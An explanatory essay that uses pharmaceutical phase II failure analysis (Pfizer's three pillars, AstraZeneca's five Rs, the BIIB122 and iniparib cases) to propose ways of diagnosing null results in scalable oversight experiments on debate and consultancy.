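# What Drug-Trial Failure Analysis Can Teach About Null Results in Scalable Oversight

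## What a null result is in drug trials and in oversight experiments

A null result is one in which a treatment shows no detectable advantage over its comparison. Pharmaceutical researchers often get null results, especially in phase II, the first trial stage that seriously tests whether a drug helps patients, and they have developed checks to find out what went wrong. Researchers also get null results in scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety that looks for ways to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system.

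Emraclidine was a candidate drug for schizophrenia, and patients in an early trial improved on it. In November 2024 its owner, AbbVie, announced that the drug had not beaten placebo on the standard symptom scale in either of two phase II trials. According to the review *Xanomeline–Trospium Validates Muscarinic Agonism as an Effective Non-Dopaminergic Treatment for Schizophrenia*, emraclidine may act too narrowly, but the dose, the trial design or how the body handles the drug could also account for the failure.

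The oversight experiment used AI models that are now old. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and an invented language, and let them consult a model that was right three times in four. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

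We can't tell from either outcome alone what caused it. The idea behind emraclidine may be mistaken, or too little of the drug may have reached the brain. Reading both arguments may not help laypeople, or it may help only those who spend more than seven minutes on a question, which was the median time in the experiment.

### Targets, trial phases and success rates

A drug works by changing some molecule or process in the body, called its target. Emraclidine's target is the M4 muscarinic receptor, a protein on nerve cells that responds to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The review *Targeting muscarinic receptors for treating schizophrenia* compares the receptor to a brake because its activity quiets nerve cells that dopamine excites, which limits the excess dopamine signalling that researchers associate with psychosis. For emraclidine to work as intended, it had to enter the brain and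 strengthen the receptor's response, this had to lower dopamine signalling, and the lower signalling had to relieve symptoms. In a trial that measures only symptoms, researchers do not observe the earlier steps.

Companies test a candidate drug in people in three phases. *Step 3*, a guide for patients from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists their usual sizes. Phase I enrols 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months, mainly to learn how much of the drug the body tolerates. Phase II enrols up to several hundred people with the disease and lasts from several months to two years. Phase III enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years to show whether the drug benefits them.

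Phase II is the hardest of these to pass. The standard figures come from BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016), a count by the biotechnology industry's trade association that covers 7,455 development programmes. Over those ten years 63.2% of candidates passed phase I, 30.7% passed phase II and 58.1% passed phase III, and regulators eventually approved 85.3% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Multiplying the four rates gives the chance that a candidate entering trials reached the market:

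0.632 × 0.307 × 0.581 × 0.853 ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%.

Psychiatric drugs had the lowest phase II success rate of any disease area, 23.7%, so emraclidine's failure was ordinary. Success rates have since fallen. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) used the same database for 2014 to 2023 and found that 28.0% of candidates passed phase II and 6.7% of those entering trials won approval. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) reports no industry-wide change between 2024 and 2025.

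The rate is low mainly because a drug can pass phase I without helping patients. Phase I mainly tests safety, and phase II is generally where companies first try to show that a drug works in people. They also decide then whether to pay for phase III, and BIO notes that they drop some candidates for commercial reasons, so a 30.7% pass rate does not mean that 69.3% of the biological ideas were wrong.

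Published tallies of reasons for failure narrow this down only a little. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled data sets from 1963 to 2016 and attributed about 77% of clinical failures to biological causes and the rest to commercial, strategic and undisclosed reasons. The team, several of whom belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, takes the figure as evidence that animal tests predict human results poorly. The biological category doesn't show whether the idea behind a drug was wrong, because it includes both drugs that reached their target and did nothing and drugs that never reached it in sufficient quantity.

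Xanomeline, an older drug that activates the M4 receptor and the related M1 receptor, shows why the difference matters. It gave encouraging results in two Eli Lilly trials, but it also acted outside the brain, and the resulting nausea, vomiting and sweating ended its development. Around 2010, scientists at PureTech Health and Karuna Therapeutics proposed combining it with trospium, a bladder drug that blocks muscarinic receptors in the rest of the body but does not readily enter the brain. The combination beat placebo in all three of its main trials and won US approval, which showed that xanomeline's targets were sound. The success also makes emraclidine's results harder to interpret, because xanomeline acts on both receptors and emraclidine acts on only one.

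### Scalable oversight, sandwiching and debate

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements of the systems' answers, but those judgements stop being useful when people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight research tries to keep them useful by helping the judge, the person or weaker model that must decide which answer is right. The help often comes from another AI system, and the set procedure for giving it is called a protocol.

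Testing a protocol requires questions that the judge cannot reliably answer alone but someone else can. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 sandwiching proposal meets this requirement by having non-experts answer questions about a subject with a model's help and having experts check the outcome. It is called sandwiching because the model's expertise falls between that of the participants and that of the experts.

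Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2022 and found that people working with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that some of the gain came from people answering what they already knew and trusting the model on everything else. The pattern is not conclusive, since people may also have talked longest about the hardest questions. But positive results need diagnosis too, because if participants did use this strategy, the benefit will shrink as models come to know everything that the participants know.

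Debate is the protocol researchers have studied most closely in this way. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on true arguments being systematically more persuasive to the judge than false ones, for instance because an opponent can point out the flaw in a false argument.

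Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. In open consultancy the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, so the same trusting judge scores 75% if the adviser is right 75% of the time. This makes open consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues used, much harder for debate to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also prefer it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, arguing that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. The same debate could therefore show a benefit when compared with assigned-answer consultancy and a null result when compared with open consultancy.

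Experiments on debate have had mixed results so far. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which debate helped and others in which it did not, including 2022 experiments with short debates about reading passages.

### Four explanations of a null result

A null result has four kinds of explanation: the idea is wrong, the treatment was too weak or badly made, the experimenters chose the wrong participants or cases, or the trial could not have detected a benefit. The first is an idea failure, and the other three are implementation failures, in which a sound principle was not properly put into effect or tested. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021) does not use this grouping, but gives examples of all four from trials of drugs for the cognitive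 symptoms of schizophrenia.

A drug can fail because the idea behind it is wrong. Scientists don't understand the causes of schizophrenia well, and Zhu warns that a drug with a single target may do little within a complex network of nerve cells. Such a drug could change its target as intended and still not help the patient. Debate would fail in the same way if true arguments had no advantage over false ones. Carro and colleagues found a hint of this when they let panels of AI judges deliberate. In panels of identical judges, a judge in the minority gave way more often when it held the right answer than when it held the wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, so the problem may be the make-up of the panel rather than the principle behind debate.

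A trial can produce a null result because patients took too little of the treatment or because the treatment was badly made. Zhu cites an estimate that about half of people with schizophrenia do not take their medication as prescribed, so a trial in this population partly measures outcomes in patients who missed doses. Pfizer reviewed its own phase II programmes and found many in which nobody could tell whether the trial had tested the drug's mechanism.

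A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues raises a similar doubt. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw a model's answer, and half also received a list of research questions the model had written to help them check it. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%. On the questions where the model was wrong, experts thought at least one item on each list would probably steer a layperson towards the right answer, but often fewer than half of the items would. The null result may therefore be due to the quality of these lists rather than to the idea of giving people research questions.

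Elasky and colleagues could say more about why their protocol sometimes failed, because they measured the quality of the help the judge received. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Debate raised judges' scores in three of five pairings of models. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

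An experiment can produce a null result because it tested the wrong participants or cases. Zhu reports from an earlier review that only 10 of 87 trials of add-on drugs for cognitive impairment in schizophrenia required patients to have an objectively measured deficit. The other trials probably included patients with little impairment to treat. In oversight experiments, the choice of judge may matter as much. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished higher. Weaker AI models showed no comparable gain in most settings. An experimenter who had tested only those models might have concluded that debate does not work.

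The choice of questions can hide a benefit in the same way. In the first Recchia experiment, people who read both arguments gained on the questions the model got wrong, but these made up only a quarter of the total.

**A trial may be unable to detect a benefit.** Zhu points to trials with too few patients and to treatment periods of eight weeks or less. Placebo responses also make a benefit harder to detect. *Emerging non-D2 receptor-based therapies for schizophrenia*, a 2026 review, cites an FDA analysis of schizophrenia trials in which the average improvement on placebo grew from 6.4 points before 2009 to 10.5 points afterwards, while the drugs' advantage over placebo shrank from 8.6 points to 5.8. Analysts disagree about whether the placebo response explains emraclidine's failure. In BioSpace's *AbbVie Shares Plummet 12% as Cerevel Schizophrenia Asset Fails Phase II Trials*, analysts at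 Stifel noted a very high placebo response in both trials, but BMO Capital Markets urged investors not to blame the result on it.

The two experiments by Recchia and colleagues differ in how well they could detect a benefit. They chose the first experiment's sample size to test whether people with a model's help beat the model alone, not whether reading both arguments helps, and each person answered only four questions. In the second, each person answered 48 questions, and scores varied so little between people that an average gain of more than about two percentage points is hard to reconcile with the data. Too small a sample is therefore a weak explanation for the research list's null result, but a poor list or unsuitable participants could still explain it.

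| Explanation | In a drug trial | In an oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong idea | Changing the target does not relieve the disease | Good help, properly used, does not bring judges closer to the truth |
| Too little or badly made treatment | Too little drug reaches the target, or the drug is poorly designed | Debaters or critics offer little of use, or judges get too little time with it |
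| Wrong participants or cases | Patients lack the problem that the drug corrects | Judges cannot use the help, or the questions leave little to correct |
| Trial unable to detect a benefit | Too few patients, too short a trial or a large placebo response | Too few judgements, or a comparison that leaves no room to improve |

The table is a proposal that still needs testing. No published work appears to make this comparison systematically. The drug column is based on causes that pharmaceutical researchers report, but the pairing with oversight is an inference that may be wrong in places.

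The comparison with drug trials is weak where it separates the treatment from the participant. Pharmacologists can measure the amount of a drug in the blood without knowing who the patient is. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic was useful only if it classified answers better than the judge, so the strength of the treatment depended on the judge. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the judges also checked the proposed answer less often once a critic had spoken, so those failures belong in two rows of the table.

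The treatment may also change during an experiment. A tablet has the same composition for every patient in a trial, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly although the model had been wrong when first asked the question. In 20 of them, the model simply supported the right answer this time.

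## How drug companies sort failed phase II programmes

In 2012 Pfizer published a review of 44 of its drug programmes that had reached a phase II decision between 2005 and 2009. The reviewers wanted to know what separated the drugs that went on to phase III from those that did not. Most of the failures were due to lack of efficacy. But in 19 of the 44 programmes (43%), the reviewers could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the drug's mechanism, meaning the change in its target that was supposed to help patients. A null result in one of those 19 programmes is weak evidence against the idea behind the drug.

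### The three pillars

The reviewers sorted the programmes by the evidence that each drug had met what they called the three pillars of survival. The first is exposure, which means that enough of the drug reached the place where it had to act and stayed there long enough. The second is binding to the target, and the third is pharmacological activity, which means that the target's function then changed. A drug can reach its target without binding to it, or bind without having much effect, so evidence for one pillar does not guarantee the others.

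Zhu describes how researchers can gather this evidence for a drug that acts in the brain. They cannot directly measure the drug in a living person's brain, so they measure it in spinal fluid, or in blood if the drug passes freely between the two. They estimate binding with a PET scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to show how much of the target the drug occupies. To look for activity, they can record the brain's electrical responses or give cognitive tests, usually in a placebo-controlled study lasting 10 to 14 days. Zhu advises deciding before such a study how large an effect will count as success.

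Ten of Pfizer's 44 programmes (23%) went on to phase III. Eight of them were among the 14 programmes with evidence of exposure, binding and activity. None were among the 12 with little or no such evidence, and two were among the other 18.

Paul Morgan, the review's first author, gave a fuller breakdown at a conference, and the slides appear in *Improving Productivity in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (Rogge, 2015). He counted 45 programmes, with one more in the best-documented group than in the published review.

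| Evidence | Programmes | Tested the mechanism | Started phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, binding and activity | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Exposure and binding | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Binding and activity | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Little or none | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the 12 programmes with evidence of exposure and binding did not test the mechanism, so showing that a drug had attached to its target was often not enough. The six programmes with evidence of binding and activity had measured the drug only in blood, but five of them still tested the mechanism. None of the six reached phase III. Unless Pfizer stopped those five for commercial or safety reasons, their failures are stronger evidence against the ideas behind the drugs than the 12 failures in the bottom row are.

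The same review is also cited for a different success rate. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020), a review of biological measurements for a group of Parkinson's drugs, reports that Pfizer judged 32% of the programmes (14 programmes) positive when it met to decide whether a drug had shown promise in patients. Only ten programmes started phase III, so Pfizer apparently dropped about four drugs after a positive result.

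Kelly and West also write that nearly all the terminated programmes had not tested their mechanism adequately, but of the 34 programmes that did not reach phase III, at most 19 left the mechanism in doubt.

### The ladder of measurements

The pillars cover the early part of a longer chain. Morgan's slides in the Rogge collection include a scheme, published by Visser and colleagues in 2013, that runs from a drug's concentration to its effect on patients. Each step depends on the one before, so the first measurement to come out wrong shows roughly where the treatment failed. The measurements and most of the examples in the table below come from the scheme, but the last column is an inference from its logic.

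| Measurement | Example | Likely problem if this is the first to come out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration | Free drug in the blood or at the target | The dose was too low, or the drug did not get there |
| Target occupancy | Share of receptors bound, from a PET scan | The drug arrived but bound too weakly |
| Biochemical response | Amount of an enzyme's product | The drug bound without changing what the target does |
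| Physiological response | A change in a tissue involved in the disease | The body compensated, or the target matters less than expected |
| Disease marker | A measure of the disease process | The tissue's response does not affect the disease |
| Patient outcome | Pain relief | The disease process does not drive the symptoms, or the trial could not detect the benefit |

A break early in the sequence usually suggests a problem with the drug or the dose, while a later break is more likely to suggest a problem with the idea being tested. *Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder*, for example, attributes the phase II failure of the drug BNC210 to insufficient exposure. If that is right, the trial provided little evidence about whether the drug's target was a good one. The scheme also has a category for genes and other traits that predict which patients will respond. This helps researchers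 check whether they chose suitable participants.

Researchers often don't know how much target engagement a patient needs, so it can be hard to tell whether the measured level was too low. According to *Quantifying the probability of pharmacological success to inform compound progression decisions*, they often estimate the required level from indirect evidence such as genetics, epidemiology and animal research. If a drug occupies 60% of its target receptors and patients do not improve, the idea that acting on that target would help them may be wrong, or the drug may have needed to occupy 90%.

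Where researchers measure a drug's action also matters, because a drug can act on its target in one tissue but not in the tissue that causes the disease. Visser's scheme puts responses unrelated to the disease in a separate category. Companies routinely collect detailed data on how a drug moves through the body, but Kelly and West warn that these data poorly predict whether the drug will show the intended mechanism.

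Zhu also points out that the brain recordings and cognitive tests researchers use to show activity may not predict the broader cognitive score that decides a phase II trial. The pillars can therefore show that a trial tested an idea, but not that the idea is right.

Researchers could build a similar ladder for debate, although this is an inference from the drug scheme. Its steps might be, in order, whether a debater raises the decisive point, whether the judge understands it, whether the judge changes their mind because of it, and whether the judge's answers become more accurate. Elasky and colleagues measured something near the start of this ladder when they tested how well the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers who record only final accuracy cannot tell which step failed.

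### AstraZeneca's five criteria

AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and asked broader questions than Pfizer had. Bio-IT World's *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014) reports that the company had let an exceptional number of compounds through phase I by industry standards, then lost a disproportionate number in phase II.

The reviewers covered more than 80% of the compounds in the portfolio. They left out old projects, projects whose data they could not easily obtain, and biological drugs such as antibodies. For each remaining project, they drafted an evaluation, filled in a survey of about 200 questions, held interviews where they needed more information, and settled the evaluation in working sessions. The survey questions included whether there had been evidence that the drug bound adequately to its target, and what the project's efficacy biomarkers (biological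 measurements meant to show that the drug was working) had actually measured.

From this work AstraZeneca drew up five criteria, which it calls the five Rs:

- The right target: strong evidence links the target to the disease.
- The right tissue: enough of the drug reaches the tissue where it must act, and researchers understand how its effects depend on its concentration.
- The right safety: there is a clear margin between the doses that help and the doses that harm.
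- The right patients: the company has identified the people most likely to respond.
- The right commercial potential: the drug offers something that future standard treatments will not.

The company added a sixth factor, the right culture, because the criteria help little unless teams base their decisions on them.

The right tissue criterion includes most of what Pfizer's pillars cover. The target and patient criteria correspond to two of the other explanations of a null result, a wrong idea and unsuitable participants. None of the five criteria directly addresses another explanation, that the trial could not have detected a benefit, so a team that checked only these criteria could miss it.

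A project could also have several problems at once. In a sample assessment from the slides in the Rogge collection, the assessors had reason to doubt both the idea behind a cancer drug and the way the trial had tested it. The drug had failed for lack of efficacy in the later part of phase II. The assessors noted good laboratory evidence for the target but a lack of good clinical evidence, and added that the choice of chemotherapy might have made the result worse.

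Bio-IT World reports that in 40% of the projects AstraZeneca closed for lack of efficacy, teams said they had lacked either data clearly linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. According to James Barrett, another speaker in the Rogge collection, 82% of projects with efficacy biomarkers at the start of phase IIa (the early part of phase II) were successful or still running, compared with 29% of projects without them. Some of the projects still running may have failed later.

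AstraZeneca began revising its research strategy in 2011 and made the five criteria central to it. In 2005–2010, 4% of its candidates made it from nomination, when the company selects a compound for development, to the end of phase III. For 2012–2016, the company reported a rate of 19%. Kelly and West describe this as an improvement of 19%, but the rate rose by 15 percentage points.

The later projects also had an unusually low failure rate in the pooled data of Filipova and colleagues. Of 102 AstraZeneca candidates from 2012 to 2016, 78.3% failed between phase I and approval. The failure rate was between 87% and 95% in every other data set the team assigned to the 2000s or 2010s.

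### Why tallies of failure disagree

Reviewers can put the same failure into different categories. If too little of a drug reached the brain and patients did not improve, Pfizer's reviewers would have said the trial had not tested the mechanism, and AstraZeneca's would have classed the failure as a "right tissue" problem. In a tally that lists only safety, efficacy and commercial reasons, it would probably count as a lack of efficacy. Filipova and colleagues would count it as biological.

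The 77% figure for biological failures is an average over 36 data sets from 17 papers. The share ranged from 52% to 100% across those data sets. Some of this variation is expected, because some data sets cover only phase I and others cover later phases.

Some of it may come from how the original papers and the team classified the reasons. The non-biological category includes drugs stopped for undisclosed reasons. Some of these may have been stopped because they did not work, so the true biological share could be higher. The average also weights each data set equally, regardless of how many drugs it contains, and some drugs probably appear in more than one data set.

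Narrower categories also give inconsistent results. A slide in the Rogge collection compares the kinds of harm that stopped drugs in clinical trials. Harm to the nervous system accounted for 38% of the 33 drugs stopped at AstraZeneca but only 2% of the 63 in an unpublished data set from 2008. The companies may have been developing different kinds of drug, or their reviewers may have classified the same harms differently.

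A tally of null results in oversight would have the same problem. A single category for debates that did not help the judge would mix cases in which the debaters were weak with cases in which the principle behind debate was wrong.

### Objections to the reviews

Pfizer's review is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for its main pattern. The 14 programmes with all the evidence and the 12 with little or none make 26 in total. Eight of these went on to phase III, and all eight were among the 14. If the evidence had no connection with success, the probability of this would be

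C(14, 8) / C(26, 8) = 3,003 / 1,562,275 ≈ 0.002,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programmes from n. That is about one in 500. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Eight successes in 14 programmes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 33% and 79%.

Confounding is a more serious problem. A team working on a well-understood target may already have a PET tracer, a reliable biomarker and a good estimate of the dose from work on earlier drugs. It is also more likely to succeed, because earlier research has shown that the target matters. Good measurement and success could both result from the choice of target, in which case adding the same measurements to a project with a poor target would not make it succeed.

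BioCentury's *AZ turns in a report card for its 5R framework* (2018) points out that AstraZeneca's figures cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and argues that novel biology would be a more informative test. Morgan's case study for the five criteria, the lung cancer drug AZD9291, fits this description. Three earlier drugs already acted on the same protein, although AstraZeneca designed AZD9291 to work against a mutation that makes tumours resistant to treatment.

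Kelly and West cite an analysis of 1,079 cancer drugs, far more than Pfizer reviewed. Of the drugs developed with biomarkers, 24% succeeded, compared with 6% of the others. The comparison has the same weakness as Pfizer's, because the teams with biomarkers may again have had better-understood targets.

The reviewers also knew how each project had ended. Someone who knows that a drug failed may judge the evidence for it more harshly, and a successful project has longer to collect evidence than one that stops early. AstraZeneca's judgements about targets are more vulnerable to these problems than its comparison of projects with and without biomarkers, which used the biomarkers a project had at the start of phase IIa. Barrett's slides quote the view that "a target is not validated until a drug works in the clinic". By that standard, a project whose drug failed could not have shown in advance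 that it had the right target.

Company staff wrote both reviews from internal data that outsiders cannot easily check. Bio-IT World observed that AstraZeneca's review, which gave new reasons for optimism, could help the company resist a takeover by Pfizer. Pfizer had less to gain from announcing that it could not interpret 43% of its own programmes, so that figure is easier to believe than the later reports of improvement. Even so, a research department may be more comfortable saying that it never tested an idea than that the idea was wrong.

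These objections mostly concern the claim that better evidence leads to more successful drugs. They are weaker against using the pillars to diagnose failures, which is the use oversight researchers mainly need. If a drug fails and nobody measured whether it reached its target, we can't rule out that it didn't, whatever made other programmes succeed.

### Pfizer's later success rate

Pfizer's results did eventually improve. Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate* gives the company's five-year average for phase II as 15% through 2015 and its later rate as 52% through 2020. The phase I rate stayed at 48%, and the phase III rate rose from 70% to 85%. Multiplying the rates gives the overall chance of success:

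Through 2015: 0.48 × 0.15 × 0.70 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

Through 2020: 0.48 × 0.52 × 0.85 ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

These match the overall rates that Pfizer reported. Most of the gain came from phase II, since the change in the phase II success rate alone would have raised the overall rate to about 17%.

A company can raise its phase II success rate by stopping more of its doubtful drugs in phase I. Chancellor found that the industry's phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40%, as companies stopped more drugs early. Pfizer's phase I success rate did not change, so stricter selection in phase I does not explain its improvement. Pfizer could still have become more selective before phase I.

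The timing is only modest evidence for the pillars. Pfizer published its review in 2012, but its average phase II success rate through 2015 was still 15%. Some delay is natural because many of the drugs in those trials would have entered development before the review. The delay also makes it harder to credit the review, because Pfizer changed much else in the meantime.

Fierce Biotech notes that Pfizer had left neuroscience, where drugs fail unusually often. Introducing an interview with Mikael Dolsten, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Mullard reports that the company had also narrowed its work to five therapeutic areas, halved the number of candidates in trials and expanded beyond its earlier focus on small molecules. Any of these changes could raise the success rate without better evidence about exposure or binding.

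Pfizer's own staff also give several causes for the turnaround. *Reviving an R&D pipeline* (Wu, Fernando and colleagues, 2020) dates its start to 2010, two years before the review appeared, and describes only early signs of success. *Achieving end-to-end success in the clinic* (Fernando, Menon and colleagues, 2022) credits a decision-making method called Signs of Clinical Activity and the company's choices of biology and type of drug. Better evidence about mechanisms may have contributed to those choices, but Pfizer made the changes together and had no comparison group.

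Wider trends in the industry probably explain little of the rise in Pfizer's phase II success rate. *The endless frontier*, an analysis of more than 50,000 projects from 1990 to 2017, found that failure rates had recently been falling at every clinical stage. Chancellor's figures for 2014 to 2023 show the opposite trend. Either way, the industry's average phase II success rate was 29% in the comparison Fierce Biotech reports, far below Pfizer's 52%.

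The overall figures are also unstable. Pfizer reported a rate of 9% through 2019 and 21% through 2020. Its *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed* puts the rate at 18% by the end of 2022, although the phase II rate had reached 60% by the end of 2021.

One problem with multiplying phase success rates is that it combines different groups of drugs. The drugs that finish phase III in a given period mostly entered phase I years earlier, perhaps under a different strategy. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, criticise earlier benchmarks for biases in this method and for covering too few years. They instead compare how many drugs entered phase I with how many won approval from 2006 to 2022.

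Pfizer's pillars may therefore have contributed to the company's improvement, but nobody can say how much. A better test would take projects with equally well-understood targets and require only some of them to show exposure, binding and activity before phase II. If the projects that met this requirement succeeded more often than the others, the choice of target could not easily explain the difference.

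## Checking that the treatment reached and acted on its target

Researchers may struggle to explain a drug's failure, even with evidence that the drug reached and changed its target, if most of that evidence comes from the wrong part of the body. Biogen (2026) announced in May that BIIB122, a drug it was developing with Denali Therapeutics, had not slowed Parkinson's disease in LUMA, a phase II trial with 648 patients. The drug had blocked more than 90% of its target's activity in the blood, but a marker of that activity in spinal fluid had fallen by about 30% at most.

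### BIIB122 and the LUMA trial

BIIB122 blocks LRRK2, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Some people inherit a variant of the LRRK2 gene that makes the enzyme overactive and raises their risk of Parkinson's. The excess activity disrupts lysosomes, the parts of a cell that break down waste, and toxic proteins may then build up in nerve cells. Most patients don't have such a variant, but researchers had also found raised LRRK2 activity in patients without one. *LRRK2 Inhibition by BIIB122 in Healthy Participants and Patients with Parkinson's Disease* (Jennings, Huntwork-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) argued that blocking the enzyme might help a broad range of patients.

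Most of that team worked for Denali or Biogen. They gave the drug or a placebo to 184 healthy people and 36 patients for up to 28 days, and measured several steps between the drug and the disease. The table shows the median changes in patients on the highest dose.

| Measurement | Where | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphate on LRRK2 itself | Blood | −90% |
| Phosphate on Rab10, a protein LRRK2 acts on directly | White blood cells | −83% |
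| Total LRRK2 | Spinal fluid | −34% |
| BMP, a fat found in lysosomes | Urine | −63% (placebo: −35%) |

The urine marker fell by 35% on placebo, so only part of the 63% is due to the drug.

The team could not measure LRRK2 activity in the patients' brains, so they had to infer it. BIIB122 was about as concentrated in spinal fluid as the unbound drug was in blood. In animals given a related drug, LRRK2 inhibition in the brain had closely matched inhibition in the blood. The team therefore projected that BIIB122 would inhibit LRRK2 about as strongly in the human brain as outside it.

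The spinal fluid results fitted this projection less well. At the two lower doses, total LRRK2 in spinal fluid fell no further than on placebo, although the same doses reduced the blood marker by 49% and 70%. Jennings and colleagues suggested that spinal fluid changes only when inhibition in the brain is high and sustained, and called for more study of how the two are related.

LUMA enrolled people aged 30 to 80 with early-stage disease and treated them for between 48 and 144 weeks. Its main outcome was the time until confirmed worsening in a patient's scores for movement and daily activities. BIIB122 did no better than placebo on this outcome or on the secondary ones. The next table lists the possible explanations, and its last column is an inference from the results Biogen announced.

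| Explanation | Evidence from LUMA | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little drug in the body | Levels in blood and spinal fluid stayed as expected | Very unlikely |
| The drug does not block LRRK2 | More than 90% inhibition in blood | No |
| The drug blocked too little LRRK2 in the brain | A spinal fluid marker fell by about 30% at most | Yes |
| Blocking LRRK2 does not help patients without a variant | The disease did not slow, but inhibition in the brain is uncertain | Yes |
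| Treatment began too late or was too short | Early-stage patients took the drug for 48 to 144 weeks | Yes |
| The benefit was too small to detect | The announcement gave no estimate of the difference from placebo | Yes |

Some evidence suggests that the drug did too little in the brain. In the early trials, the urine marker of lysosomal function fell only at doses that blocked roughly 80% or more of LRRK2 activity in the blood. If nerve cells need a similar degree of inhibition, and the spinal fluid marker reflects what happens inside them, 30% was far too little.

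This is hard to reconcile with the drug concentrations. Free drug at about the same concentration blocked more than 90% of LRRK2 activity in blood, and it isn't obvious why it would work so much less well in the brain. The marker may understate the effect. LUMA's researchers measured phosphorylated Rab10 in spinal fluid, and some of the signal may come from cells that the drug affects less, or from a background level below which the test cannot measure. Nobody yet knows whether the drug worked less well in the brain or the marker understated its effect.

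Peter Chin, Denali's chief medical officer, called LUMA "a robust test of LRRK2 inhibition using BIIB122" in idiopathic Parkinson's, meaning disease without a known cause. The claim is reasonable as worded, but a trial of a drug with a stronger effect in the brain would be a different test.

LUMA provides very little evidence about patients who carry a LRRK2 variant. They were eligible, but Biogen puts LRRK2 mutations at 4–5% of familial cases and 1–2% of other cases. If carriers enrolled in proportion, the trial had between 6 and 32 of them. Denali is now testing the drug only in carriers, in the BEACON trial, and expects data in the first half of 2027. BioCentury's *LRRK2 inhibitor failure pushes Parkinson's field toward genetic enrichment* (2026) describes a wider move towards selecting patients by genotype, although some researchers still think that LRRK2 drugs could help non-carriers.

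BEACON's researchers will measure safety, drug levels and markers of lysosomal function. If markers in spinal fluid improve, the drug probably does act in the brain, and LUMA's failure would be stronger evidence that LRRK2 does not drive the disease in most patients. If they don't improve, the drug may be too weak in the brain, or LRRK2 may matter less to lysosomes there than researchers think. The trial is not designed to show whether the drug slows Parkinson's in carriers.

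### Iniparib, a PARP inhibitor in name only

The cancer drug iniparib apparently never acted on its supposed target, unlike BIIB122, which clearly blocked its target in the blood. Its developers believed iniparib would block PARP, an enzyme that helps cells repair their DNA. Tumour cells with faulty BRCA genes have already lost another means of repair, so blocking PARP can kill them and spare healthy cells. Triple-negative breast cancers share features with BRCA-related ones, so they were an obvious choice for testing the idea.

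*Iniparib plus Chemotherapy in Metastatic Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (O'Shaughnessy, Osborne and colleagues, 2011) reports a phase II trial of 123 patients that compared chemotherapy with and without iniparib, which the paper describes as having "PARP-inhibitory activity." Median survival was 12.3 months with iniparib and 7.7 without. The trial was small, patients and doctors knew who was receiving the drug, and the iniparib group had a slightly better outlook from the start.

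The team followed the tumours with scans and monitored safety with routine laboratory tests, but did not describe any measurement of PARP. They found no significant increase in side effects and suggested that iniparib might be acting selectively on tumour cells, but a drug that did very little would also have caused no significant increase.

The benefit largely disappeared in phase III. *Phase III study of iniparib plus gemcitabine and carboplatin* (O'Shaughnessy, Hellerstedt and colleagues, 2014) compared the same treatments in 519 patients. Patients on iniparib died at 0.88 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.12, so the trial did not establish a survival benefit. Their cancer progressed at 0.79 times the rate, but this did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance.

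The ASCO Post's *Iniparib Fails to Improve Outcomes in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, a report on the first presentation of the full results, already noted that iniparib does not inhibit PARP at the concentrations it reaches in the body. Two laboratory studies then supplied the evidence. One of them, *Iniparib nonselectively modifies cysteine-containing proteins in tumor cells* (2012), compared iniparib with established PARP inhibitors. The established drugs blocked PARP and killed BRCA-deficient cells, but iniparib did neither. Its breakdown product instead attached to many unrelated proteins.

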